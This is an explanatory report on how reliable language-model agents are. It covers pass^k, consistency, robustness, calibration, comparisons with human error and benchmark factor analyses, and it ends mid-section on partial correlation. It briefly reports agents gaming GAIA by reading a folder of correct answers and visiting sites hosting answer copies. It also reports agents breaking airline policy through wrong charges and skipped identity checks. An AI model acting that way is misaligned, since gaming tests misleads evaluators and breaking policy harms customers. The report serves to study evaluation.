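# How reliable language-model agents are across tasks, and how their errors differ from people's

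## What counts as reliability, and what do we expect of people?

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, files, a database or a program that runs code. Companies give agents work that employees used to do, such as answering refund requests, fixing software faults or reconciling accounts. A manager might watch an agent match one month's supplier invoices to the payments without an error. She then has to decide whether it should do next month's invoices, and whether it should write to the suppliers who overcharged. A new employee who had done the invoices that well would probably get both jobs. Whether the agent should get them depends on how strongly its one success indicates that it would do each of them well.

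### What a success rate leaves out

The manager watched a model inside a *harness* (some papers say scaffold), the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the harness and model as being tested together, so good results in one product are weak evidence about the same model in another. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Runs of the same task can end differently because the model's output varies. Success depends on the state of things at the end of the run, so an agent that writes that it has booked a flight has still failed if the airline's database holds no reservation.

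*Accuracy* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. Most published results take this form. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* defends average pass rates as useful but warns that they can hide a lot when reported alone. For example, imagine two agents that both have 80% accuracy on the same ten tasks. The steady agent always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. The variable agent has a 0.8 probability of solving any of the ten, independently on each run. Suppose each agent attempts every task five times.

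| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that all five runs at a task succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Chance that at least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | over 99.9% |

The variable agent has a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, chance of succeeding on all five runs, and a 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, chance of succeeding on at least one. Programmers had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, because automatic tests can pick the one working program out of several. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test, added pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. This measure suits customer service because a customer whose refund goes wrong gains nothing even if the other four runs would have succeeded.

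To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three qualify, which gives 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, and on average this shortcut overestimates pass^k when there are few runs.

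A reader cannot calculate pass^k from a published accuracy alone. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time. This calculation is correct only if the agent has the same 75% chance on every task. If it always solves three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^3 is 75%. Real agents fall between these two patterns. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of tool use, GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 83% and a pass^3 of 58%.

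The manager's choice between the two imaginary agents should depend on the job. She can find the steady agent's two bad tasks and keep them for a person, and after that its work needs little checking. The variable agent has no particular bad tasks that she could take away. But if checking takes little effort, she can rerun it until the result passes, and it will complete tasks that the steady agent never finishes. She cannot tell from one good run which agent she has.

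*Reliability* covers what accuracy omits: how repeatable, robust and predictable an agent's behaviour is, and how limited its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where inspectors want to know more than average performance.

- *Consistency* is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way. (They also track whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources.)
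- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, when a database returns its fields in another order, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- *Predictability* concerns how well the agent's stated confidence tracks its results.
- *Safety*, in their narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the damage is. A badly formatted reply and a deleted file each cost one failure in an accuracy score.

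Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. At their true success rates, the steady agent scores 1 and the variable agent 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of capability. This is fair over most of the range, but an agent that succeeds in every run is necessarily consistent. They also point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reads its output, yet unfit to work alone.

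Predictability includes two measures that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs to which it assigns 80% confidence should succeed. *Discrimination* is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures, usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the steady agent reports 80% confidence on all ten tasks. Its calibration is perfect, but the manager can't tell from the scores which two tasks to keep back. If it instead reports 60% on the eight tasks it solves and 50% on the two it fails, its calibration is poor, but a cut-off at 55% separates the failures from the successes. The Brier score reflects both properties. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is one minus the mean squared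 gap between confidence and outcome, and the uninformative 80% still scores 0.84 out of 1.

### Two meanings of prediction

The claim that competence on one task predicts competence on another can be about a population of models or about a single agent. People often treat evidence for one version as evidence for the other.

Across models, the claim is that those that lead at one kind of work also lead at others. For example, three models might solve 60%, 75% and 90% of a set of coding tasks, and 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of legal tasks. The ranking is the same on both sets, and the scores are perfectly correlated, so a buyer choosing among the three can safely go by the coding scores. But a manager who already has the best model and has seen it succeed at coding would be wrong to give it a legal task, because it fails 70% of them.

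For a single agent, the claim is that success at X shows it can do Y. This can be true even when scores on X and Y are uncorrelated across models. If every model on the market solves about 95% of both sets of tasks, and the differences between models are noise, then a model's rank on one set doesn't predict its rank on the other, but the manager can still expect a good result on either.

The two claims are nearly equivalent when an agent is general, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) defines, roughly, as having regular results at each level of difficulty. Of two perfectly general agents, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. The manager could then infer from an agent's result on one hard task how it would do on all the easier ones, provided that she judges difficulty the same way the benchmark measures it.

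A model that can answer everything another model can, and more, may still do worse in use. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two hypothetical models. The first answers every arithmetic question and nothing else. The second answers every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the first will use it only for arithmetic and get correct answers. Someone who tries the second may conclude that it can do mathematics and ask it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. Their inference would be right for a student, because students learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus.

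### What people expect of each other

A manager who gives an employee a second job because the first went well is relying on several expectations about people, perhaps without ever having put them into words. She expects skills to last, so that someone who could reconcile the accounts in March can do it in April. She expects someone who can do the hard task to be able to do the easy one. She expects mistakes to occur mostly near the limits of what a person knows, and the person to have some sense of being near those limits. She also expects people to remember corrections, so that an employee who learns on Monday that a supplier has changed its bank details does not pay the old account on Thursday.

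Some evidence suggests that people carry these habits over to machines. In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and were then free to revise the estimate. The 18,972 judgements covered 79 kinds of task from two standard test collections. For most randomly paired questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, a small language model could predict the change from the text of the questions, so their generalising followed a pattern. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that the researchers also asked about human answerers. Participants judged quite well whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but did much worse when the answerer was a language model.

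Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found in laboratory experiments that people have a related habit of judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. They take a failure on a task humans find easy, or a success on one humans find hard, as strong evidence of the AI's general performance, which can lead them to adopt it too readily or too reluctantly. The survey dealt with single answers to exam-style questions, which differ from an agent's work in an accounts department, but the manager is about to make the same inference.

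People are less regular than the four rules suggest, and the psychologist James Reason's account of human error shows where the exceptions lie. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) separates failures of execution, which include slips and lapses, from mistakes, which are failures of planning or problem-solving. A clerk who means to pay £1,450 but types £1,540 has made a *slip*, because his plan was right but his attention failed. A clerk who stops to take a phone call and forgets to send the confirmation afterwards has had a *lapse*, which is a failure of memory. A clerk who adds sales tax to an exempt order because he believes the tax applies has made a *mistake*, because he did what he intended but the plan was wrong. According to *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, mistakes can come from missing knowledge or from applying a plan to a situation it does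 not fit.

Slips and lapses have different causes from mistakes and need different remedies. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, advises employers that slips and lapses happen in familiar work, often to highly trained people, and that training cannot eliminate them, though better task design makes them rarer. Training does prevent mistakes. The rule that "correction sticks" therefore applies fairly well to the clerk who misunderstood the tax, but poorly to the one who transposed two digits and already knew the right figure. The rule about awareness is weaker still, since HSE describes a mistake as doing the wrong thing while believing it to be right. HSE does maintain that human failure "is not random". It varies with distraction, time pressure, workload and competence, all of which a manager can observe and partly control.

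In their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) claim that language models break these regularities. Human errors, they write, cluster at the limits of a person's knowledge, and someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. They say that language models make errors at seemingly random times and evenly across subjects, and express as much confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. A company that wants a model's help with a business problem therefore can't only check that the model is right about what makes a product profitable, because it could still be wrong about something as basic as what money is.

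Of the two imaginary agents, Schneier and Sanders's human worker resembles the steady one and their language model the variable one. The essay gives examples but no measurements, and it describes the models of early 2025, so its claim is best treated as a hypothesis. If it is right, an agent's failures should have little to do with the subject or difficulty of the task, success in one run should be a poor guide to the next, and the agent's stated confidence should distinguish successes from failures no better than chance. Any one of these predictions could be false while the others hold.

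The human half of the contrast is too simple, because it describes mistakes but leaves out slips, which people make even in what they know best. Schneier and Sanders themselves list similarities between people and language models. The wording of a question influences both language models and respondents to opinion polls. Some models retain the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, perhaps as people do.

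### Which people?

Comparing agents with people also requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. These people may be experts, average workers or novices, and recent benchmarks differ widely in which they use.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in experimental research, used specialists instead. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, from employers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The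 experts had an AI model, Opus 4.8, to write code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

A human baseline is higher when it counts the best attempt at each task instead of the average. Suppose two experts each solve half the tasks, independently. Their average is 50%, but at least one of them succeeds on 75% of the tasks, which is the human equivalent of pass@2. An agent with 60% accuracy scores above the first baseline and below the second. Poor working conditions can instead make the human baseline artificially low, so that the model looks more capable than it is. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use.

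For the manager, the relevant baseline is whoever would otherwise do the invoices, with the time and software that person would really have. A sample of the general public would mostly fail at the job because they lack training, so almost any working agent would look impressive by comparison. The choice of baseline affects the kinds of human error in the comparison as well as the human score. According to HSE, people without proper training are prone to mistakes, while slips and lapses are common in work that people know well. An agent that misapplies a tax rule may therefore look ordinary compared with a trainee but very odd compared with an accountant with twenty years' experience.

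## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

Suppose the manager gives the agent the same month's invoices again, with the same files and instructions but none of its earlier work. This is the easiest version of her question, because nothing about the task has changed. Rabanser and colleagues tested it on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They had each agent repeat every task under identical conditions, then with reworded requests, failing tools and altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

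### The two benchmarks

GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, contains questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, typically getting more than 90% right. To answer one, an agent might need to find a figure on a website, open an attached spreadsheet or run a short program. Each question has one short answer, and the agent passes only if its answer matches. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, from those that take one or two steps to those that take six or more.

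The other benchmark is the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. A simulated customer might ask for an earlier flight or a refund. The agent looks up the booking, applies the airline's policy and changes the database, and it passes only if the final database is correct. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline test, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Such errors also distort measures of confidence, because an agent that solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

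Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's current results, explains that GAIA needed repairs too. The harness had kept the correct answers in a folder that the agents could read, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that came with an Excel file, which lowered their accuracy but raised their consistency because they failed those tasks every time. The figures below date from after these repairs.

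### How often a success repeats

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs, or in none, scores 1. With four successes, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.36, so a single failure lowers a perfect score by almost two-thirds. With three successes, the score is 0.04. An early draft of the paper had an error in the formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the consistency figures in that draft are out of date.

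The table compares an early small model with two recent ones. The GAIA scores are from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test, and the airline scores are from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

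| Model and release date | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: outcome consistency | GAIA: overall reliability | Airline: accuracy | Airline: outcome consistency | Airline: overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

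The manager is asking only about repeated success, but the consistency score also counts repeated failure, so we need accuracy as well to work out the answer. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.60 over five runs means that in about 25% of pairs of runs on the same question, one run succeeded and the other failed. The success comes first in half of those pairs, or 12.5% of all pairs. Since 62.8% of runs succeed, a success is followed by a failure about 20% of the time (12.5/62.8) and by another success about 80% of the time.

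On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 repeated its successes 92% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku repeated its successes only a little over half the time on either benchmark. The most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA, which solved 79% of the questions, repeated its successes more than 90% of the time. One success is therefore evidence, though not proof, that an agent will succeed on the next run of the same task. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, it raises the expected success rate from 63% to 80%.

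The airline figures seem to come from three runs of each task, although the protocol calls for five. The published score of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five per task) rounds to it. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks and mixed results on the other five. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) found that, on data-analysis tasks, one agent was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs built on the same model, which is between GPT-5.5's rates on the two benchmarks.

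### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' accuracy rose rapidly over 24 months but their reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench's airline test because its tools allow only a few kinds of action, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

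The overall score understates the progress that matters to the manager, because weak agents already score high on it, which leaves later models little room to improve. Claude 3 Haiku solved only a fifth of the airline tasks but scored 0.98 for robustness, because faults and rewording took away little of the accuracy it had. It also scored well on consistency because it failed the same tasks every time. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, outcome consistency on GAIA barely changed, but the chance that a success would repeat rose from about 60% to about 80%.

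The same problem affects the paper's surprising finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a task. This may be part of the reason, but an agent that solves only 13% of tasks has a minimum consistency score of about 0.55, even if its successes are entirely random, whereas at 63% accuracy the minimum is about 0.07. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.84 on GAIA mostly reflects consistent failure. Three agents with accuracies between 68% and 80% also scored 0.84, so capable agents can be consistent too.

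When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for similarity in its mix of actions and 0.53 for similarity in their order. This variation matters little to someone who wants only the answer, but it makes the work harder to audit. Agents' use of resources also varied between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency in resource use, which implies that measures such as cost and running time had a standard deviation of roughly half their average. For most models, costs became less predictable on the harder questions.

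### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so the model always picked the most probable one. In principle, the same request should then produce the same text.

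Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the standard number format of most programming languages, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A model provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. One different word in a search query may bring up a different web page, and two runs of the same task can then reach different answers.

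Runs can vary for reasons other than rounding. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the researchers left them on the companies' default settings, which may include some deliberate randomness. The web changes between runs on GAIA, and the customer in the airline tasks is a language model whose replies can vary. A manager therefore can't count on lowering the temperature to remove the variation. Agents in ordinary use may vary more than the agents in these tests, since Rabanser and colleagues note that the best accuracy sometimes requires a temperature above zero.

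### Rephrased requests and broken tools

The manager's colleagues won't all word a request the way she does. To measure how much this matters, Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations. For example, one rewrite of a question about the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The researchers then divided each agent's accuracy on the rewrites by its accuracy on the originals, and counted any ratio above 1 as 1.

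On GAIA, the agents kept between 66% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 100% of their accuracy. GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy on GAIA and all of it on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom that GAIA gives an agent. A refund request in unusual words still requires the same few database operations, but an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start with a different search and never recover.

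The rewrites are not perfectly equivalent. Another version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, which removes two of the steps the agent would have to take. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from changes in difficulty. Because the ratio cannot exceed 1, an agent that does better on an easier version gets no higher score.

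Agents appeared to cope much better with technical faults than with changes in wording, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. When the researchers made tools time out, return server errors or send back incomplete data, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA, while GPT-5.2 kept only 62%. Most agents also did well when they renamed database fields or changed the format of dates and times.

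The comparison is unfair because the agents met far fewer faults than rewordings. In every reworded task, the agent saw the new wording from the start. A fault affected one tool call in five, but the published outline of the code shows the software around the tool then retrying the call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of cases. If the experiments followed this outline, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls, and an agent that made ten calls had roughly a one in five chance of seeing any error. The results are good evidence that wording matters on open-ended tasks, but weak evidence that agents can work with unreliable tools. The researchers say that their faults and format changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in use.

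### Confidence and broken rules

An unreliable agent would be easier to manage if it could detect which of its runs had failed. After each task, with the full record of its work available to the agent, Rabanser and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They scored these ratings for calibration and discrimination, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A discrimination score of 0.5 is chance.

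| | GAIA: calibration | GAIA: discrimination | Airline: calibration | Airline: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Calibration improved greatly between the older and newer models, and Rabanser and colleagues single out the Claude family as the best calibrated. They suggest that training after the initial learning stage has made models less overconfident. Rising accuracy could also explain part of the improvement, because it brings an overconfident agent's accuracy closer to its reported confidence even if that confidence stays the same. An agent that reported 75% confidence on every GAIA question would have a calibration score of 0.38 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.88 at GPT-5.5's, the same scores those two models received. Accuracy alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's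 calibration, because it scored higher than the 0.58 that a fixed 75% would have given it.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. The most accurate agent on GAIA has a discrimination score of 0.57, so its confidence barely helps in choosing which answers to check. Even on the airline tasks, most agents would have gained no accuracy by handing their least confident cases to a person. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain.

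To score safety, the researchers had GPT-4o check the records of the airline conversations against rules such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. GPT-4o flagged at least one broken rule in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's attempts and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The average severity of violations fell much less, from 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.6 for GPT-5.5, on a scale that counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-4o's own mistakes in judging affect these figures.

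Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is one minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 on the airline tasks. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score at least 0.99. They recommend that companies require an agent to meet a safety condition before using it, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for poor safety.

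### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability as much as the steady and variable agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need separate measures of reliability, because an agent that succeeds at everything is consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. They argue that the measures are still needed because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

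The reply is correct for agents that solve 60% or 80% of their tasks, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as the variable agent's 0.36, but at 95% it cannot fall below 0.81. A separate consistency score therefore adds little for a narrow job that an agent nearly always does correctly. However, high accuracy does not guarantee robustness or safety. An agent could pass every test as originally worded and fail when a customer phrases the request differently, or it could give the right refund without checking the customer's identity.

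Consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest leaving out any of their measures that don't suit the job.

The evidence also covers only two benchmarks, each with a single harness, and the researchers expect that other harnesses could give quite different results. They have not yet tested dedicated coding products such as Claude Code. There are only 26 airline tasks, so an agent that learns to solve one more gains almost four percentage points of accuracy. The newest model in the results dates from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, so later agents may repeat their successes more often.

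### People who see the same case twice

People are also inconsistent, and psychologists call the unwanted variation in their judgments *noise*. The closest human equivalent of rerunning an agent is showing a professional the same case twice, far enough apart that they probably won't remember it.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 fingerprint examiners on about 25 pairs of prints each, which the examiners had compared around seven months earlier. The examiners had to decide whether the prints matched, did not match or were inconclusive. They repeated their decision on 90% of the pairs that came from the same finger and 86% of those that did not. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", and few were from a match to a non-match or the reverse. In the first test, examiners had wrongly declared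 a match four times among these pairs, and they repeated none of these errors. When they had wrongly decided that prints from the same finger did not match, they repeated the error only 30% of the time.

Estimates of quantities can vary much more. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, asked seven experienced software professionals over three months to estimate how much work 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice, and a person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average.

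Two of GPT-5.5's runs disagreed about 13% of the time on the airline tasks and 25% of the time on GAIA. The airline rate is close to the examiners', but the two are only loosely comparable. The examiners made a single judgment with three possible answers, while an agent takes many steps and then either passes or fails. Two GAIA runs that give different wrong answers count as consistent, but an examiner who moves from a wrong exclusion to "inconclusive" counts as having changed a decision. The software professionals' estimates have no pass mark, so a 71% difference can't be converted into a failure rate. Months also passed between the human decisions, and in that time people forget, learn and change their standards, whereas the agents' runs used the same model with no memory of the previous attempt.

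The fingerprint results show that trained people make errors that a second attempt would often correct, so their errors don't all come from fixed gaps in knowledge. In this respect the examiners resemble the variable agent more than the steady one. At work, though, a clerk who reconciles the same invoices twice will usually remember how she did it the first time. An agent that starts afresh has no such memory unless its harness supplies one, so a correct first attempt does not make the second more likely to succeed.

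## Are agents that do better at one kind of task better at others?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including those that resemble paid work. If the manager is still choosing which agent to buy, the model that is best at matching invoices is therefore likely to write good letters to suppliers too. The evidence is much weaker when the choice is among the few best models, as hers probably will be.

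### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because some scores are percentages and others are ratings, they convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below its column's average. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, so twelve benchmarks give 66 correlations. A correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A rank correlation uses the models' positions (first, second, third) instead of their scores.

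If all the correlations are positive, the models may differ in a general ability that helps on every benchmark. Factor analysis estimates how much of the pattern such an ability could explain. In its simplest form, it treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × general ability + a part specific to that benchmark

The loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the general ability. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers start with the correlations and find the loadings that best reproduce them. They add more factors if one factor leaves too much unexplained.

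A *general factor* is a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in the scores. It summarises the scores and need not match any mechanism inside the models. Separate skills could produce the same pattern if they all improved with each new generation of models.

### Benchmarks that resemble paid work

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores on a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with a single harness. The scores date from 6 July 2026 and cover 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for reasoning or effort. Zhu counts four of the twelve benchmarks as economic:

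- GDPval rates models by comparing their work on professional tasks in pairs.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 contains tasks for an agent at a computer's command line.
- τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking are successors to the customer-service test τ-bench, and the second of them is set in a bank.

The other eight cover science questions, physics problems, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

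All 66 correlations were positive, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explain together. That share depends on the method, rising to 90.2% with one row per model and to 94.5% with ranks in place of scores, but the first factor is by far the largest in every version.

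To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the table of scores with tables of random numbers of the same size. The strongest factor in the real scores explained as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks, while the strongest in the random tables rarely exceeded 1.79. The second strongest factor in the real scores explained as much as 0.91 benchmarks, below the 1.57 that chance could produce. Only one factor passed this test, before and after an adjustment for the models' release dates, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

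In the three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge that penalises invented answers, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than either customer-service test. The factor is therefore hard to interpret as a separate ability to do paid work.

Zhu also predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, and tested the predictions on models that were not used to fit them. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in the scores being predicted. Three factors explained 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Oddly, the first factor alone explained only 11%, so the plain average is the better measure of general ability here.

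Three factors predicted scores better than the average only with linear methods, which use a weighted sum. With tree methods, which sort models into groups by cut-offs, their squared error was 0.18 or 0.23 higher than the average's. The tree methods also made larger errors overall, so Zhu gives more weight to the linear results. Either way, a manager would lose little by using the average.

The typical prediction error was still 0.47 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points on a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Some models were much further from their predicted scores. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below its own. When Zhu predicted scores on one economic benchmark, the eleven predictors always included the other three. Zhu did not hide all four at once,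 so we don't know how well academic scores alone would predict an agent's performance at work.

### Newer and larger models

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which may explain much of the correlation. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. To adjust for this, Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis on the remainders. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

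A ranking that mixes last year's models with this month's is therefore partly a ranking by age, which doesn't help a manager choosing among models released at about the same time. But a single factor still dominated the adjusted scores, so age doesn't fully explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

Earlier studies looked instead at model size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. One was David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). According to Zhu, they found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests taken by 591 models, and a correlation of about 0.6 between the general factor and size.

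Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. He compared their scores on 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. Models that did better on one kind tended to do better on others. The rank correlation between two kinds averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. When he used fitted curves to remove the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

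Kearns nonetheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. A conventional analysis of his data gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. His preferred model, which includes size, gave three substantial factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But it also rescales the scores to allow for guessing, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

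Even if model size fully explained the correlation, the manager could still use it. A model that matches invoices well because it is large will probably write good letters for the same reason. The adjusted figure of 0.48 matters more to someone who already knows the models' sizes and wants to know what a benchmark score adds. The manager often can't know the sizes, because companies don't publish them for most leading models.

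### Models of equal overall ability

In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) conclude that strong performance on one family of tasks does not carry over to others, which seems to contradict the findings above. They tested 45 models that read images of documents. The 13 tasks included transcribing a page, listing the people and organisations it names, answering questions about tables, and translating. The models gave a single answer to each task, without using tools. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for each model's general ability.

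Their measure of general ability was a model's average score on the remaining tasks. To control for it when comparing transcription with translation, one predicts each model's transcription score from this average and notes how far the real score is above or below the prediction. One then does the same for translation and correlates the two sets of gaps. The result is a partial correlation, which can also be calculated directly:

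partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₐ × r₂ₐ) / √((1 − r₁ₐ²)(1 − r₂ₐ²))

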